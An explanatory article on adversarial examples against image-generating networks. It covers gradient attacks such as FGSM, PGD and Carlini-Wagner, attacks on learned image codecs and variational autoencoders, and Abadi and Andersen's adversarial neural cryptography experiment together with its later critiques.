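# Adversarial attacks on learned image compression and video generation

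## Adversarial examples, and what changes when a network outputs an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network produce a wrong output. Most research concerns classifiers, which take an image and return a label such as "bus" or "ostrich". A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier return a different label. Networks that output an image or a video have the same weakness. These include learned image codecs, which compress images with trained neural networks, and image-to-video generators, which animate a still photograph, usually following a text prompt. People can exploit this weakness for harm or for protection. An attacker might want a codec to store a ruined copy of a photograph, while a photographer might want to stop strangers from animating her portrait. Both would add a faint pattern to the image before the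 network receives it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and found near-identical versions that it labelled "ostrich". On images of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while designed changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

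### Finding the change

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label f(x) to an image x. Write x∗ for the altered image. The attacker then has a choice of two problems, which Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, set side by side. In the untargeted problem any wrong label will do:

find the x∗ closest to x such that f(x∗) ≠ f(x).

In the targeted problem the attacker picks a label k beforehand:

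find the x∗ closest to x such that f(x∗) = k.

Which adversarial example is "closest" depends on how distance is measured. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner describe the three measures in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. They concede that none matches human perception exactly.

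Under the L∞ distance, an attack has a perturbation budget, written ε, and may change every value in the image at once by up to that amount. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 100 end up anywhere between 92 and 108. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression as a defence for classifiers, gives 4/255 as the usual budget for ImageNet photographs and 8/255 for the much smaller images in CIFAR-10. Two values of ε are comparable only if they limit the same quantity, and some papers define ε differently. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, use it for the mean squared change over the whole image and set it to 0.0001, which is a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels, though single pixels can change by more.

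Once the budget is fixed, the problem turns round. Instead of the smallest change that works, the attacker looks for the most damaging change that fits. The tool for this is the network's loss function L, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, shows for each pixel value whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

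x∗ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. Each value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In one of their demonstrations a shift of about one brightness level was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to an input can fool a network because their effects add up. Suppose a network computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε · m · n. A colour photograph of 768 × 512 pixels holds about 1.18 million values. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.001, the score rises by almost 12, although no value has moved by more than a hundredth of the brightness range. Random noise of the same strength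 pushes the score up about as often as down, so most of its effect cancels. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in this way.

A single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small ones and checks the budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's robustness. Its update is

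xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ],

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π clips every value that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel with value 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108; the fifth step would take it to 110, and the clipping returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, because the other pixels have moved too, the pixel turns back. For a targeted attack the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label k and steps down instead of up.

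PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the choice of point matters little. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a classifier able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. *Keep It Real* adds that PGD breaks most defences that the attacker knows in full, provided the attacker gives it the right objective.

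Carlini and Wagner stayed with the original problem of the smallest change. The condition f(x∗) = k is awkward for an optimizer, because a label jumps from one value to another and gives no hint of being nearly right. They replaced it with a function g that falls smoothly and reaches zero exactly when the label becomes k. In their preferred version, g is the lead of the highest-scoring other label over k. The attacker then minimizes a sum over the perturbation δ:

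size of δ + c · g(x + δ).

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the optimizer hardly changes the image and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. A binary search finds the smallest c that works. This is slow, and Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimization steps each when they compared objectives. But it also finds weaknesses that faster methods miss. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and Carlini and Wagner broke it on every image they tried. The choice of objective matters even when the goal is simply a wrong label. Of the seven versions of g they tested, the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three.

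### A codec made of neural networks

A lossy image codec makes a file smaller by storing an approximation of the image. *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli, 2016) describes a codec whose parts are trained together, and its design is still the basic one. An encoder network turns the image into a latent, a compact set of numbers, and quantization rounds each number to the nearest integer. An entropy model predicts how likely each integer value is, and an entropy coder uses these predictions to write the integers to the file, with fewer bits for more likely values. A decoder network then turns the integers back into an image, called the reconstruction.

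A toy example can show the steps with simple arithmetic in place of the networks. The input is a grey picture of four pixels in a row, with brightness 52, 54, 90 and 92. The encoder computes the average brightness, 72, and half the difference between the averages of the dark and bright pairs, 19. It divides both by 10, which gives the latent (7.2, 1.9). Quantization rounds this to (7, 2). The decoder multiplies by 10 to get 70 and 20, then returns 70 − 20 = 50 for both left pixels and 70 + 20 = 90 for both right pixels. The latent stores two numbers instead of four, and the decoded picture has lost some detail.

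How much detail to lose is a matter of training. The codec's loss is

L = R + λ · D,

where R is the rate, the number of bits in the file, D is the distortion, here the mean squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction, and λ says how much distortion counts against bits. In the toy, the errors are 2, 4, 0 and 2 levels, so D = 6. Suppose that the file takes 5 bits. With λ = 0.5 the loss is 5 + 3 = 8. A coarser encoder that divided by 20 would store (4, 1) and return 60, 60, 100 and 100. If that took 3 bits, its distortion of 66 would bring the loss to 36, and training would favour the finer encoder. With λ = 0.01 the order reverses: 5.06 for the finer encoder, 3.66 for the coarser one. Ballé and colleagues trained a separate codec for each λ, on 6,507 photographs.

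Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in a latent value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ballé and colleagues replaced rounding during training with random noise as wide as the rounding interval, which provides a usable gradient. An attacker who wants a gradient through the codec has the same problem and can use a similar substitute.

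Newer codecs have far larger networks and better entropy models, and most store a second, smaller latent that helps predict the first. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, a survey by Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), still describes the same chain and loss. On many public tests, learned codecs now compress better than JPEG and the still-image modes of the latest conventional video standards.

That loss is an average over ordinary photographs, so it can be low even when the codec does very badly on unusual inputs, including images designed to make it fail. The toy example shows a small version of this problem. Raising all four pixels by 4 levels makes the average 76. The first latent value becomes 7.6, which rounds to 8, and the decoder returns 60, 60, 100 and 100. Rounding turns the 4-level change in the input into a 10-level change in the output. In a real codec, Chen and Ma point to the successive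 network layers, which can amplify a well-chosen perturbation until it causes visible damage.

### What the attacker knows

All the attacks above need gradients, and computing them requires a copy of the network. Researchers therefore classify attacks by the attacker's access. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole system, including any defence. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows the model but not the defence. Researchers simulate this by preparing the perturbation with the defence off and testing it with the defence on. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither, and can only try inputs and observe the outputs, or prepare the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

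Attacks are measurably more effective when the attacker has more access to the network. One network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest white-box attack, and more than 64% against black-box attacks. Adversarial examples also transfer unevenly between networks. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples made against one digit classifier on another, between 2% and 87% of them misled the second classifier, depending on the pair. Black-box and grey-box attacks are therefore a weaker test of a defence than white-box attacks.

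The white-box setting is realistic for compression because receivers need the matching decoder to open a compressed file, so the industry agrees on standards and publishes them. One such standard is JPEG AI, which JPEG, the committee behind the familiar image format, describes as the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. ISO (2025) published its core part in September 2025, and ITU (2026) lists the reference software, which includes an encoder, a decoder and training scripts, as a separate part of the standard. Before the standard existed, Chen and Ma had already argued that if everyone can reproduce a codec, attackers can too. Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it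 except the key. Because a codec has no key, applying this principle means assuming that the attacker knows the whole system.

The argument is stronger for the decoder than for the encoder. In *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard*, Esenlik, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that JPEG AI fixes the decoding process and the file format but lets companies write their own encoders, and that products rarely use the reference software directly. An adversarial image goes through the encoder first, so if a phone maker has trained a private encoder, the attacker has to prepare the image on the published one and rely on transfer. Chen and Ma found transfer between different codecs to be fairly weak. White-box results therefore describe what can happen to users of the published encoder, but are closer to an upper limit for everyone else.

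### When the output is an image

The untargeted and targeted problems that define an attack on a classifier must be changed before they can apply to a codec. The untargeted condition, f(x∗) ≠ f(x), is too easy to meet, because almost any change to a codec's input changes its output a little, even when the altered image is harmless. The targeted condition is too strict, because no attacker can expect a reconstruction to match a chosen picture in every pixel. Errors in an image vary by degree, so each condition has to be replaced by a quantity that the attacker increases or decreases.

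Chen and Ma's version of the untargeted problem reads, with f now standing for the whole codec and D for a distance between two images:

maximize D(f(x), f(x∗)) while D(x, x∗) < ε.

For the targeted problem, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, choose a target picture q and write, in the same notation:

minimize D(f(x∗), q) while no value in x changes by more than ε.

The altered image must still pass for the original, as before, and only the objective changes. The algorithms need little rewriting because PGD already maximizes a continuous loss, which the attacker can replace with the new objective.

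Carlini and Wagner's search for c could stop at the smallest value that flipped the label. Chen and Ma adapted the attack to codecs by replacing g with the distortion of the output, which has no such threshold for success. Their binary search has to balance the distortion against a level of input change that they chose. Anyone who reports a successful attack on a codec must therefore also say how much damage counts as success, and on which scale, such as the pixel-error measure PSNR.

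An image can also be wrong in more ways than a label can. Attacks on codecs fall into four groups by goal, and most attacks on video generators fit the same groups.

| Attacker's goal | Quantity to push | Result for a codec |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output | Distance from the normal output, upwards | The decoded photograph shows blotches or false textures |
| Steer it to a chosen output | Distance from the chosen picture, downwards | The receiver sees a different picture from the one sent |
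| Raise the cost of producing it | Bits in the compressed file, upwards | The file takes more storage and bandwidth |
| Mislead a system that uses it | Error of the later system, upwards | A classifier mislabels the decoded photograph |

The third goal has no counterpart in the two classifier problems, because a label takes up the same space whatever it is. *MALICE* (2022) pursues this goal with one white-box and one black-box attack on learned codecs, and measures success by the increase in bits per pixel. Success at the fourth goal is again yes or no, since the final output is a label, but the perturbation must first survive compression. In tests by Liang, Pun and Lin, a perturbation budget of 8/255 left a classifier with 0.4% accuracy on images that had passed through an undefended codec. The goals also overlap in practice. Chen and Ma designed their perturbations only to distort the picture,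 but the compressed files grew as well.

Attacks that use the same update rule can differ in difficulty. PGD is close to perfect against classifiers, but Liang and colleagues found that ordinary PGD fails to make a codec's whole output match a chosen picture at 768 × 512 pixels. The attacker has to change only one label to fool a classifier, but here has to get more than a million output values right at once. To do this, the attacker can change only the same number of input values, each within the budget.

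## Neural networks that learn to encrypt: Abadi and Andersen's experiment

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, asked whether neural networks can learn to hide information from another neural network without being given a cipher. The main difficulty here is also judging an output made of many values. The eavesdropper network guesses the whole message, so its guess can be partly right, and Abadi and Andersen had to decide how wrong it should be. Making the guess as wrong as possible would not hide the message, because an eavesdropper that got every bit wrong could recover it by flipping every bit.

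### Alice, Bob and Eve

Cryptographers traditionally call the sender of a secret message Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. In this experiment, all three are neural networks. Alice takes an N-bit plaintext message P and a secret key K of N random bits, and outputs a ciphertext C. Bob reconstructs P from C and K, while Eve outputs a reconstruction from C alone. Eve can intercept ciphertexts but cannot alter them or send its own. Each message has a new key.

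The one-time pad, a long-known method, solves this task perfectly. It combines each plaintext bit with one key bit by XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. The plaintext 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101, and a second XOR with the same key restores 1011. Without the key, 1101 could stand for any of the sixteen four-bit messages, all equally likely.

Abadi and Andersen chose a design that could learn this kind of mixing but did not have it built in. Alice's first layer can combine any of the 2N input bits with any others. Four convolutional layers, which slide a small window along their input, then produce a ciphertext of N decimal numbers between −1 and 1, rather than bits. Bob has the same layout with its own weights, and Eve's layout is the same except that it has no input for the key.

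### Why the eavesdropper should be half wrong

The experiment measures each reconstruction by its L1 distance from the plaintext, the sum of the absolute errors over all N values:

L_B = Σ |Pᵢ − Bobᵢ| and L_E = Σ |Pᵢ − Eveᵢ|.

Each loss is roughly the number of bits the network gets wrong. Training Eve means lowering L_E. Alice and Bob train together, and a natural loss for the pair is L_B − L_E, which falls when Bob makes fewer errors or Eve makes more.

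Abadi and Andersen start from this formula, but with L_E computed for the best possible Eve against the current Alice. The best possible Eve never gets more than half the bits wrong on average, because it could always do better by reversing its answers. Nobody can compute the best Eve after every small change to Alice, so training uses the current Eve, which can do worse than chance. If Alice and Bob caused it to get all 16 bits wrong, its guess would contain the whole message in inverted form, and Eve could get every bit right in the next round by flipping its output.

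What Alice and Bob need is a guess that has no connection with the message. Abadi and Andersen state the goal as minimizing the mutual information between the two, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For random bits, an uninformed guess is wrong in half of them, so they replaced the subtraction with a term that is smallest at N/2:

L_AB = L_B + (N/2 − L_E)² / (N/2)².

For N = 16, the new term is 0 when Eve gets 8 bits wrong. With 6 wrong bits it is (8 − 6)²/8² = 0.0625. It has the same value with 10 wrong bits, because flipping every bit of a guess with 10 errors leaves 6. It reaches 1 when Eve gets either 0 or all 16 bits wrong.

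Squaring keeps the term small when Eve gets about half the bits wrong. An Eve that guessed every bit at random would still get 6 or fewer wrong in about 23% of messages, and Alice and Bob should not be penalized much for that. Loss functions that depended linearly on Eve's error did not give satisfactory results. But at 7 wrong bits the squared term is only about 0.016, which leaves little pressure to remove Eve's last small advantage. Abadi and Andersen report that their trained networks typically let Eve do slightly better than chance. Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, address this with a cap, so that Alice and Bob gain from Eve's errors only until half the bits are wrong.

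The mistake is easy to make even with the original paper at hand. *Dynamic adversarial neural cryptography for ensuring privacy in smart contracts*, by Hanafi, Bokhari and colleagues (2025), applied the method to 32-bit messages for programs that execute agreements on a blockchain. It measured security partly by how often Eve fails to decrypt. In PeerJ Computer Science's *Review History*, a referee objected that if Eve almost always fails on a one-bit message, anyone can flip Eve's answer and almost always succeed. The published article still lists a high failure rate for Eve among its results, although it acknowledges that the method has no established security guarantees. Counting failures over whole messages would be misleading for a different reason, because an Eve that got 31 of 32 bits right every time would have a failure rate of 100%.

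### Twenty runs

Training alternated between one batch of up to 4,096 messages for Alice and Bob and two batches for Eve, which gave Eve a slight advantage. In one successful run with N = 16, both Bob and Eve started with high errors. Alice and Bob soon began to communicate, but Eve was gradually learning to read their code too. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob changed the code in a way that Eve could not adapt to, and by about step 15,000 Bob's error was close to zero and Eve's was close to 8 bits.

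Six of the twenty runs failed because Bob's error never fell below 0.05 bits or Eve's never rose above 7.3. For the other fourteen, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob, then retrained Eve from random weights five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. This is a small-scale adaptive attack, since each new Eve trains against the finished cipher. The retrained Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1.

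Abadi and Andersen count a run as a success if Bob's error stays within 0.05 bits and Eve gets at least 6 bits wrong, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs pass. The results are weaker when compared with random guessing, which would get 8 bits wrong on average. A mean of 6.1 wrong bits leaves 62% of the message right, and the most successful Eve got 71% right. Even the highest error, 6.97 bits, is more than one bit below chance, so all fourteen ciphers leaked some information.

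Results for 32 and 64 bits were similar, and Abhisar, Yadav and Mishra (2024) later extended the experiment to messages of up to 1,024 bits. Reducing the batch size from 4,096 messages to 512 lowered the success rate from a half to a third.

Abadi and Andersen also examined one of the learned ciphers, though not exhaustively, and found that it was not XOR. Changing one bit of the key typically caused large changes in three to six of the sixteen ciphertext values and smaller changes in others, whereas in a one-time pad it would change exactly one.

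### Hiding one value, and a public key

Sometimes only part of the information needs hiding, as when a company wants to publish a prediction about a customer without revealing one of the attributes behind it. Abadi and Andersen modeled this with four correlated random numbers, A, B, C and D. Alice received A, B and C and had to publish an estimate of D that revealed nothing about C. Alice also produced a ciphertext from which Bob, using the key, could make a better estimate of D. Eve received the public estimate and the ciphertext and tried to recover C.

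C is a continuous number here, and some values are more common than others, so chance can no longer be defined as guessing half the bits correctly. Abadi and Andersen therefore trained a comparison network, "Blind Eve", that could learn only the distribution of C. Early in training, the real Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's. The difference then shrank to zero, while Bob's estimate of D became as good as the inputs allowed. To again avoid rewarding inverted guesses, the loss for Alice and Bob penalizes the absolute value of the covariance between Eve's estimates and the true C. Estimates that consistently move opposite to C therefore add as much to the loss as estimates that move with it.

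Public-key encryption worked much less well. In this version, another network turns Bob's secret key into a public key, which Alice and Eve both see. In most runs, a retrained Eve decrypted the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, Eve still failed after five resets, but when Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read the messages again. Abadi and Andersen think this pair had probably stumbled on "security by obscurity", a scheme that is secure only until someone figures it out.

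### One eavesdropper is not every eavesdropper

In modern cryptography, a cipher is secure only if no attacker within stated limits of computing time has more than a negligible chance of learning anything from the ciphertext. The experiment tested each cipher against only a few networks of a single design, which Abadi and Andersen acknowledge gives "much weaker guarantees". Schneier (2016), in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt*, said the algorithm "isn't any good" and cited it as an example of the rule that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves. Colyer (2017), in a blog post that borrows the paper's title, replied in effect that nobody had proposed to protect real data this way, and that the experiment was interesting for what it showed adversarial training can teach a network. Both are right, but Schneier's criticism still matters for anyone who reads Eve's error as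 a measure of secrecy.

Later tests support the criticism. In *Neural Cryptography*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Modesitt, Henry and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that training converged less often than Abadi and Andersen had reported. Given 50 further rounds of training, Eve gained some advantage in about five trials out of six, and in one of those it learned to decrypt nearly 70% of the plaintext.

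Coutinho and colleagues wanted to see what the networks had learned, so they built one simple enough to interpret. It represents the bit 0 as an angle of zero and the bit 1 as half a turn. Adding two angles then performs an XOR, since two half turns bring the angle back to zero. After training, they rounded the weights to whole numbers and read off the cipher as a list of XORs.

One eight-bit cipher that they found this way used the same key bit, k₀, for two plaintext bits:

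c₁ = p₃ ⊕ k₀ and c₃ = p₁ ⊕ k₀,

where ⊕ is XOR. Combining the two ciphertext bits cancels the key and leaves c₁ ⊕ c₃ = p₁ ⊕ p₃, so anyone who intercepts the message can tell whether p₁ and p₃ are equal. A cryptographer would reject the cipher at once, yet the leak does nothing for Eve's score. Eve knows that the two bits match, say, but not whether they are both 0 or both 1. If it guesses, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, an average of one error in two bits, exactly as if it knew nothing. An eavesdropper can therefore have an error at chance level while the ciphertext reveals real information about the message. With English text instead of random bits, such relations between letters are what codebreakers look for.

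### A harder game for Eve to lose

Coutinho and colleagues fixed this by changing Eve's task. In a chosen-plaintext attack, Eve picks two messages, Alice encrypts one of them at random, and Eve has to say which. Eve could beat the cipher above every time by picking one message in which p₁ and p₃ agree and another in which they differ, then computing c₁ ⊕ c₃. The new task therefore penalizes Alice and Bob for partial leaks. Eve also trained on 60 batches for every 3 that Alice and Bob trained on. The table gives the number of runs in which the networks learned the one-time pad.

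| Key length | No Eve (10 runs) | Eve must decrypt (20 runs) | Eve picks two messages (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 8 bits | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 16 bits | 0 | 0 | 19 |

A harder test alone does not produce a good cipher. Modesitt and colleagues gave Eve a similar task, deciding whether a given ciphertext belonged to a given plaintext, but kept networks of Abadi and Andersen's design. Eve won all 100 trials with nearly perfect accuracy. Coutinho and colleagues had built their network so that it could easily learn the one-time pad, and had designed an Eve that was good at breaking the kind of cipher this network could learn. They say that designing a strong enough adversary in general is a hard open problem, and they advise against using neural networks for encryption in real systems. The one-time pad also needs a key as long as the message, and they left open whether networks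 can learn to protect a long message with a short key, as practical ciphers do.

### From bits to learned signals

Most of the recent successors work with sentences and images instead of strings of random bits. They belong to a field called semantic communication, in which a neural encoder turns a sentence or image into a latent, a radio transmits it, and a neural decoder recovers the content. An eavesdropper with a receiver can pick up the same latent.

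Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations*, work with small images. Bob reconstructs the image and names its class, while Eve tries only to name the class. There is no key, so Bob's advantage has to come from training. Without protection, Eve's accuracy catches up with Bob's as Eve's reception improves. Protection preserves a gap and lowers Bob's PSNR by at most 1.55 decibels in their reported colour-image example. Their loss for Alice and Bob subtracts Eve's classification loss directly, the form that Abadi and Andersen abandoned. With ten classes, a guess that is always wrong need not reveal much, since it may rule out only one class. But if Eve's errors were consistent, for instance if it labelled every cat a dog and every dog a cat, swapping the labels would correct them. Sagduyu and colleagues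 reduce this risk by updating Eve in every round of training.

In *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026) keep the shared key and send sentences. They return to Abadi and Andersen's original goal and penalize an estimate of the mutual information between the unencrypted latent and the signal that Eve decodes. They score each reconstruction with BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 1. On a clear channel, the penalty cut Eve's score from 0.233 to 0.071, while Bob's fell only from 0.892 to 0.877. Eve's score stayed near 0.07 at every signal strength in their results tables, which suggests a floor that Eve might reach even without a useful signal.

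The estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a low value cannot rule out a larger leak. The eavesdropper is also weaker in one important respect than the one in Abadi and Andersen's 2016 experiment, because Kaaki and colleagues did not retrain Eve against the finished system. In the 2016 experiment, retraining reduced Eve's error from above 7.3 bits to an average of 6.1. Kaaki and colleagues do not claim cryptographic secrecy or robustness to an Eve that adapts.

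Retraining Eve requires messages paired with their ciphertexts. *DeepGuard* (2025), a study of eavesdropping on transmitted images, describes how an attacker could obtain such pairs. The attacker buys a transmitter of the same type, feeds it known images, records the radio signals and trains a substitute decoder on the pairs, without seeing the encoder's weights.

### Listening and altering

Abadi and Andersen name adversarial examples as part of the background to their work. Attacks on networks that generate images resemble the experiment in structure, though this does not show that one inspired the other. In both, the output is a message made of many values, evaluating it requires a reconstruction error and a baseline, and a latent serves as a channel between two parties. An image codec's encoder and decoder correspond to Alice and Bob, but they share no key. Kos and colleagues describe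 an attack on a sender and a receiver who share an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a latent and rebuilds it.

The argument about inverted bits also applies to pictures. A photographic negative can differ from the original in nearly every pixel and still show the same scene. A large pixel error therefore does not prove that a picture is hidden. This matters less to an attacker who only wants to spoil a picture, because someone viewing a blotched photograph will not run it through an optimizer to recover the original.

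Eve improves its guess by adjusting its own weights and leaves the message and ciphertext unchanged, whereas the maker of an adversarial example alters the input. A cipher can withstand an eavesdropper like Eve and still be vulnerable to altered inputs, as recent work on conventional ciphers shows. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, studied neural networks that carry out standard ciphers exactly, without training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, explain that such a network matches the cipher when its inputs are bits, but it also accepts numbers between 0 and 1, and its outputs for those numbers expose part of the key. Gerault and colleagues added a protection that is provably secure in exact arithmetic. However, computers round numbers, and Kim and Lee recovered the first round key of a protected version of AES-128,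 a widely used cipher, with 128 chosen inputs.

In Sagduyu and colleagues' system, Eve still listens, but the defenders, rather than an attacker, make the perturbation. A helper adds a faint pattern to Alice's radio signal, computed with the fast gradient sign method or PGD, so that Eve's classifier makes errors while Bob's still works. Alice and Bob need no special training for this. PGD protected the images better than the single-step method, and more steps improved the protection further.

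## The first attacks on generative models: changing what an autoencoder reconstructs

In 2017, Kos and colleagues described a scenario in which a sender and a receiver exchange pictures over a network using copies of the same variational autoencoder (VAE). To save bandwidth, the sender transmits only each picture's latent, which the receiver decodes. An attacker also has a copy of the VAE but cannot alter the transmission, so they put a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page and wait for the sender to choose it. The sender sees a kitten and sends its latent, but the receiver's decoder turns that latent into a picture of the attacker's choice, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

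The sender and receiver can also be the same person, such as someone who saves compressed photographs to disk and opens them years later. A surveillance system that compresses video before analysing it would be vulnerable in the same way.

Kos and colleagues tested the idea on small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA, at 64 × 64 pixels). Their autoencoders were hardly practical as compressors. For example, a colour image from SVHN takes 3,072 bytes, but its latent of 1,024 numbers would take 4,096 bytes at 32 bits each. It took until 2026 for Liang and colleagues to carry out the full substitution with learned codecs on photographs of 768 × 512 pixels.

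### The VAE and the VAE-GAN

An ordinary autoencoder assigns each image a single point in the space of latents. A VAE's encoder assigns it a small cloud of points, described by a mean and a spread for each latent value. During training, the decoder receives a random point from the cloud and has to rebuild the image from that. The loss has two terms:

L_VAE = reconstruction error + KL(cloud, prior).

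The prior is a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve around zero for each latent value, and the KL divergence measures how much the cloud differs from it. This second term keeps the clouds of all images in one central region. A random point from that region should decode to a plausible new picture, which is why a VAE is a generative model.

*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) objected to measuring reconstruction error pixel by pixel, because shifting a picture slightly sideways can produce a large error even though people barely notice the shift. Its VAE-GAN adds a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and measures the error between the discriminator's internal features for the original and the reconstruction. The decoder is also trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies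 as real. This produced sharper faces, and Kos and colleagues concentrated on the VAE-GAN because its reconstructions were better.

### Three ways to steer the decoder

Write enc for the encoder, dec for the decoder and x∗ for the altered version of an image x. All three attacks search for the x∗ that minimizes

w · ‖x∗ − x‖ + attack loss,

where the weight w says how much a visible change counts. Nothing limits the change to a fixed budget, so an attack can achieve more by altering the picture more. The three attacks differ in the second term.

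The classifier attack reduces attacking an autoencoder to attacking a classifier, which researchers already knew how to do. Kos and colleagues froze the autoencoder and trained a small classifier to predict the digit from the latent, which it did with 98% accuracy on MNIST. The attack loss is this classifier's error with the target digit k as the correct label. Any existing attack on classifiers can minimize this loss without using the decoder.

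In the reconstruction-loss attack, the attacker picks a target picture q and runs it through the autoencoder once. The attack loss is L_VAE, except that the reconstruction error compares dec(enc(x∗)) with dec(enc(q)). The reconstruction of q is easier to match than q itself because the decoder may be unable to produce q exactly. The attack is slow because every step of the search requires a full reconstruction.

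The latent attack needs only the encoder. Its loss is

‖enc(x∗) − enc(q)‖,

the distance between the two latents. If the latents are equal, the decoder returns the same picture for both. On MNIST the attacker has to match 50 latent values in place of 784 pixels. The target can also be an average of many latents. An attacker who wants a thin, upright 4 but has no such picture can average the latents of several 4s that come close.

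All three searches took 1,000 optimization steps on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, was much weaker. When Kos and colleagues used it with the reconstruction loss to make the reconstructions of 100 digits differ from the normal ones, none of the VAE's outputs became a different digit, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did.

### What the attacks achieved

On MNIST, the classifier attack almost always fooled the classifier, but the decoded images were much less convincing. For nine of the ten target digits, the classifier mislabeled every attacked image and nearly always labeled it as the target. For the tenth, the digit 0, it still labeled 2% of the images correctly. Attacks aimed at 4 mostly produced shapes that looked like a 5, and none counted as a 4. Kos and colleagues attribute such failures to the classifier, which can assign high confidence to latents far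 from any in its training data, where the decoder produces nothing recognizable.

The latent attack did better. When the target was the average latent of all 4s, the autoencoder reconstructed between 54% and 100% of the attacked images as 4s, depending on the original digit.

Kos and colleagues considered the latent and reconstruction-loss attacks equally good on MNIST, but part of their evidence is doubtful. Two of their tables, one for each attack, give identical success rates for all 90 pairs of original and target digits. They attribute this to both attacks using the same target picture, but two searches with different losses would be very unlikely to agree on every count, so one table is probably an accidental copy of the other. Further tables for the reconstruction-loss attack have different numbers, most of them also high.

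On SVHN, with a picture of a 0 as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the reconstruction-loss attack. For the classifier attack, Kos and colleagues found no value of w that worked. The table shows the mean L2 distance by which each attack changed the images and the time it took to make 1,000 adversarial examples.

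| Attack | MNIST, change | MNIST, seconds | SVHN, change | SVHN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Reconstruction loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

The best attack depended on the dataset, although Kos and colleagues conclude that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results". On MNIST, the latent attack was the fastest and changed the images least. On SVHN, it succeeded most often but also changed the images most. On CelebA, they report that the reconstruction-loss attack gave better results than the latent attack, with a smaller change to the images (8.98 against 9.78).

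These changes were all large by later standards. The latent attack's 2.96 on MNIST corresponds to a typical change of about 27 brightness levels per pixel, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Kos and colleagues print twelve altered house numbers, of which two look like zeros even before compression and two more can be read either way. A sender who looked closely at such a picture would not be deceived, so these cases do not fit the kitten scenario.

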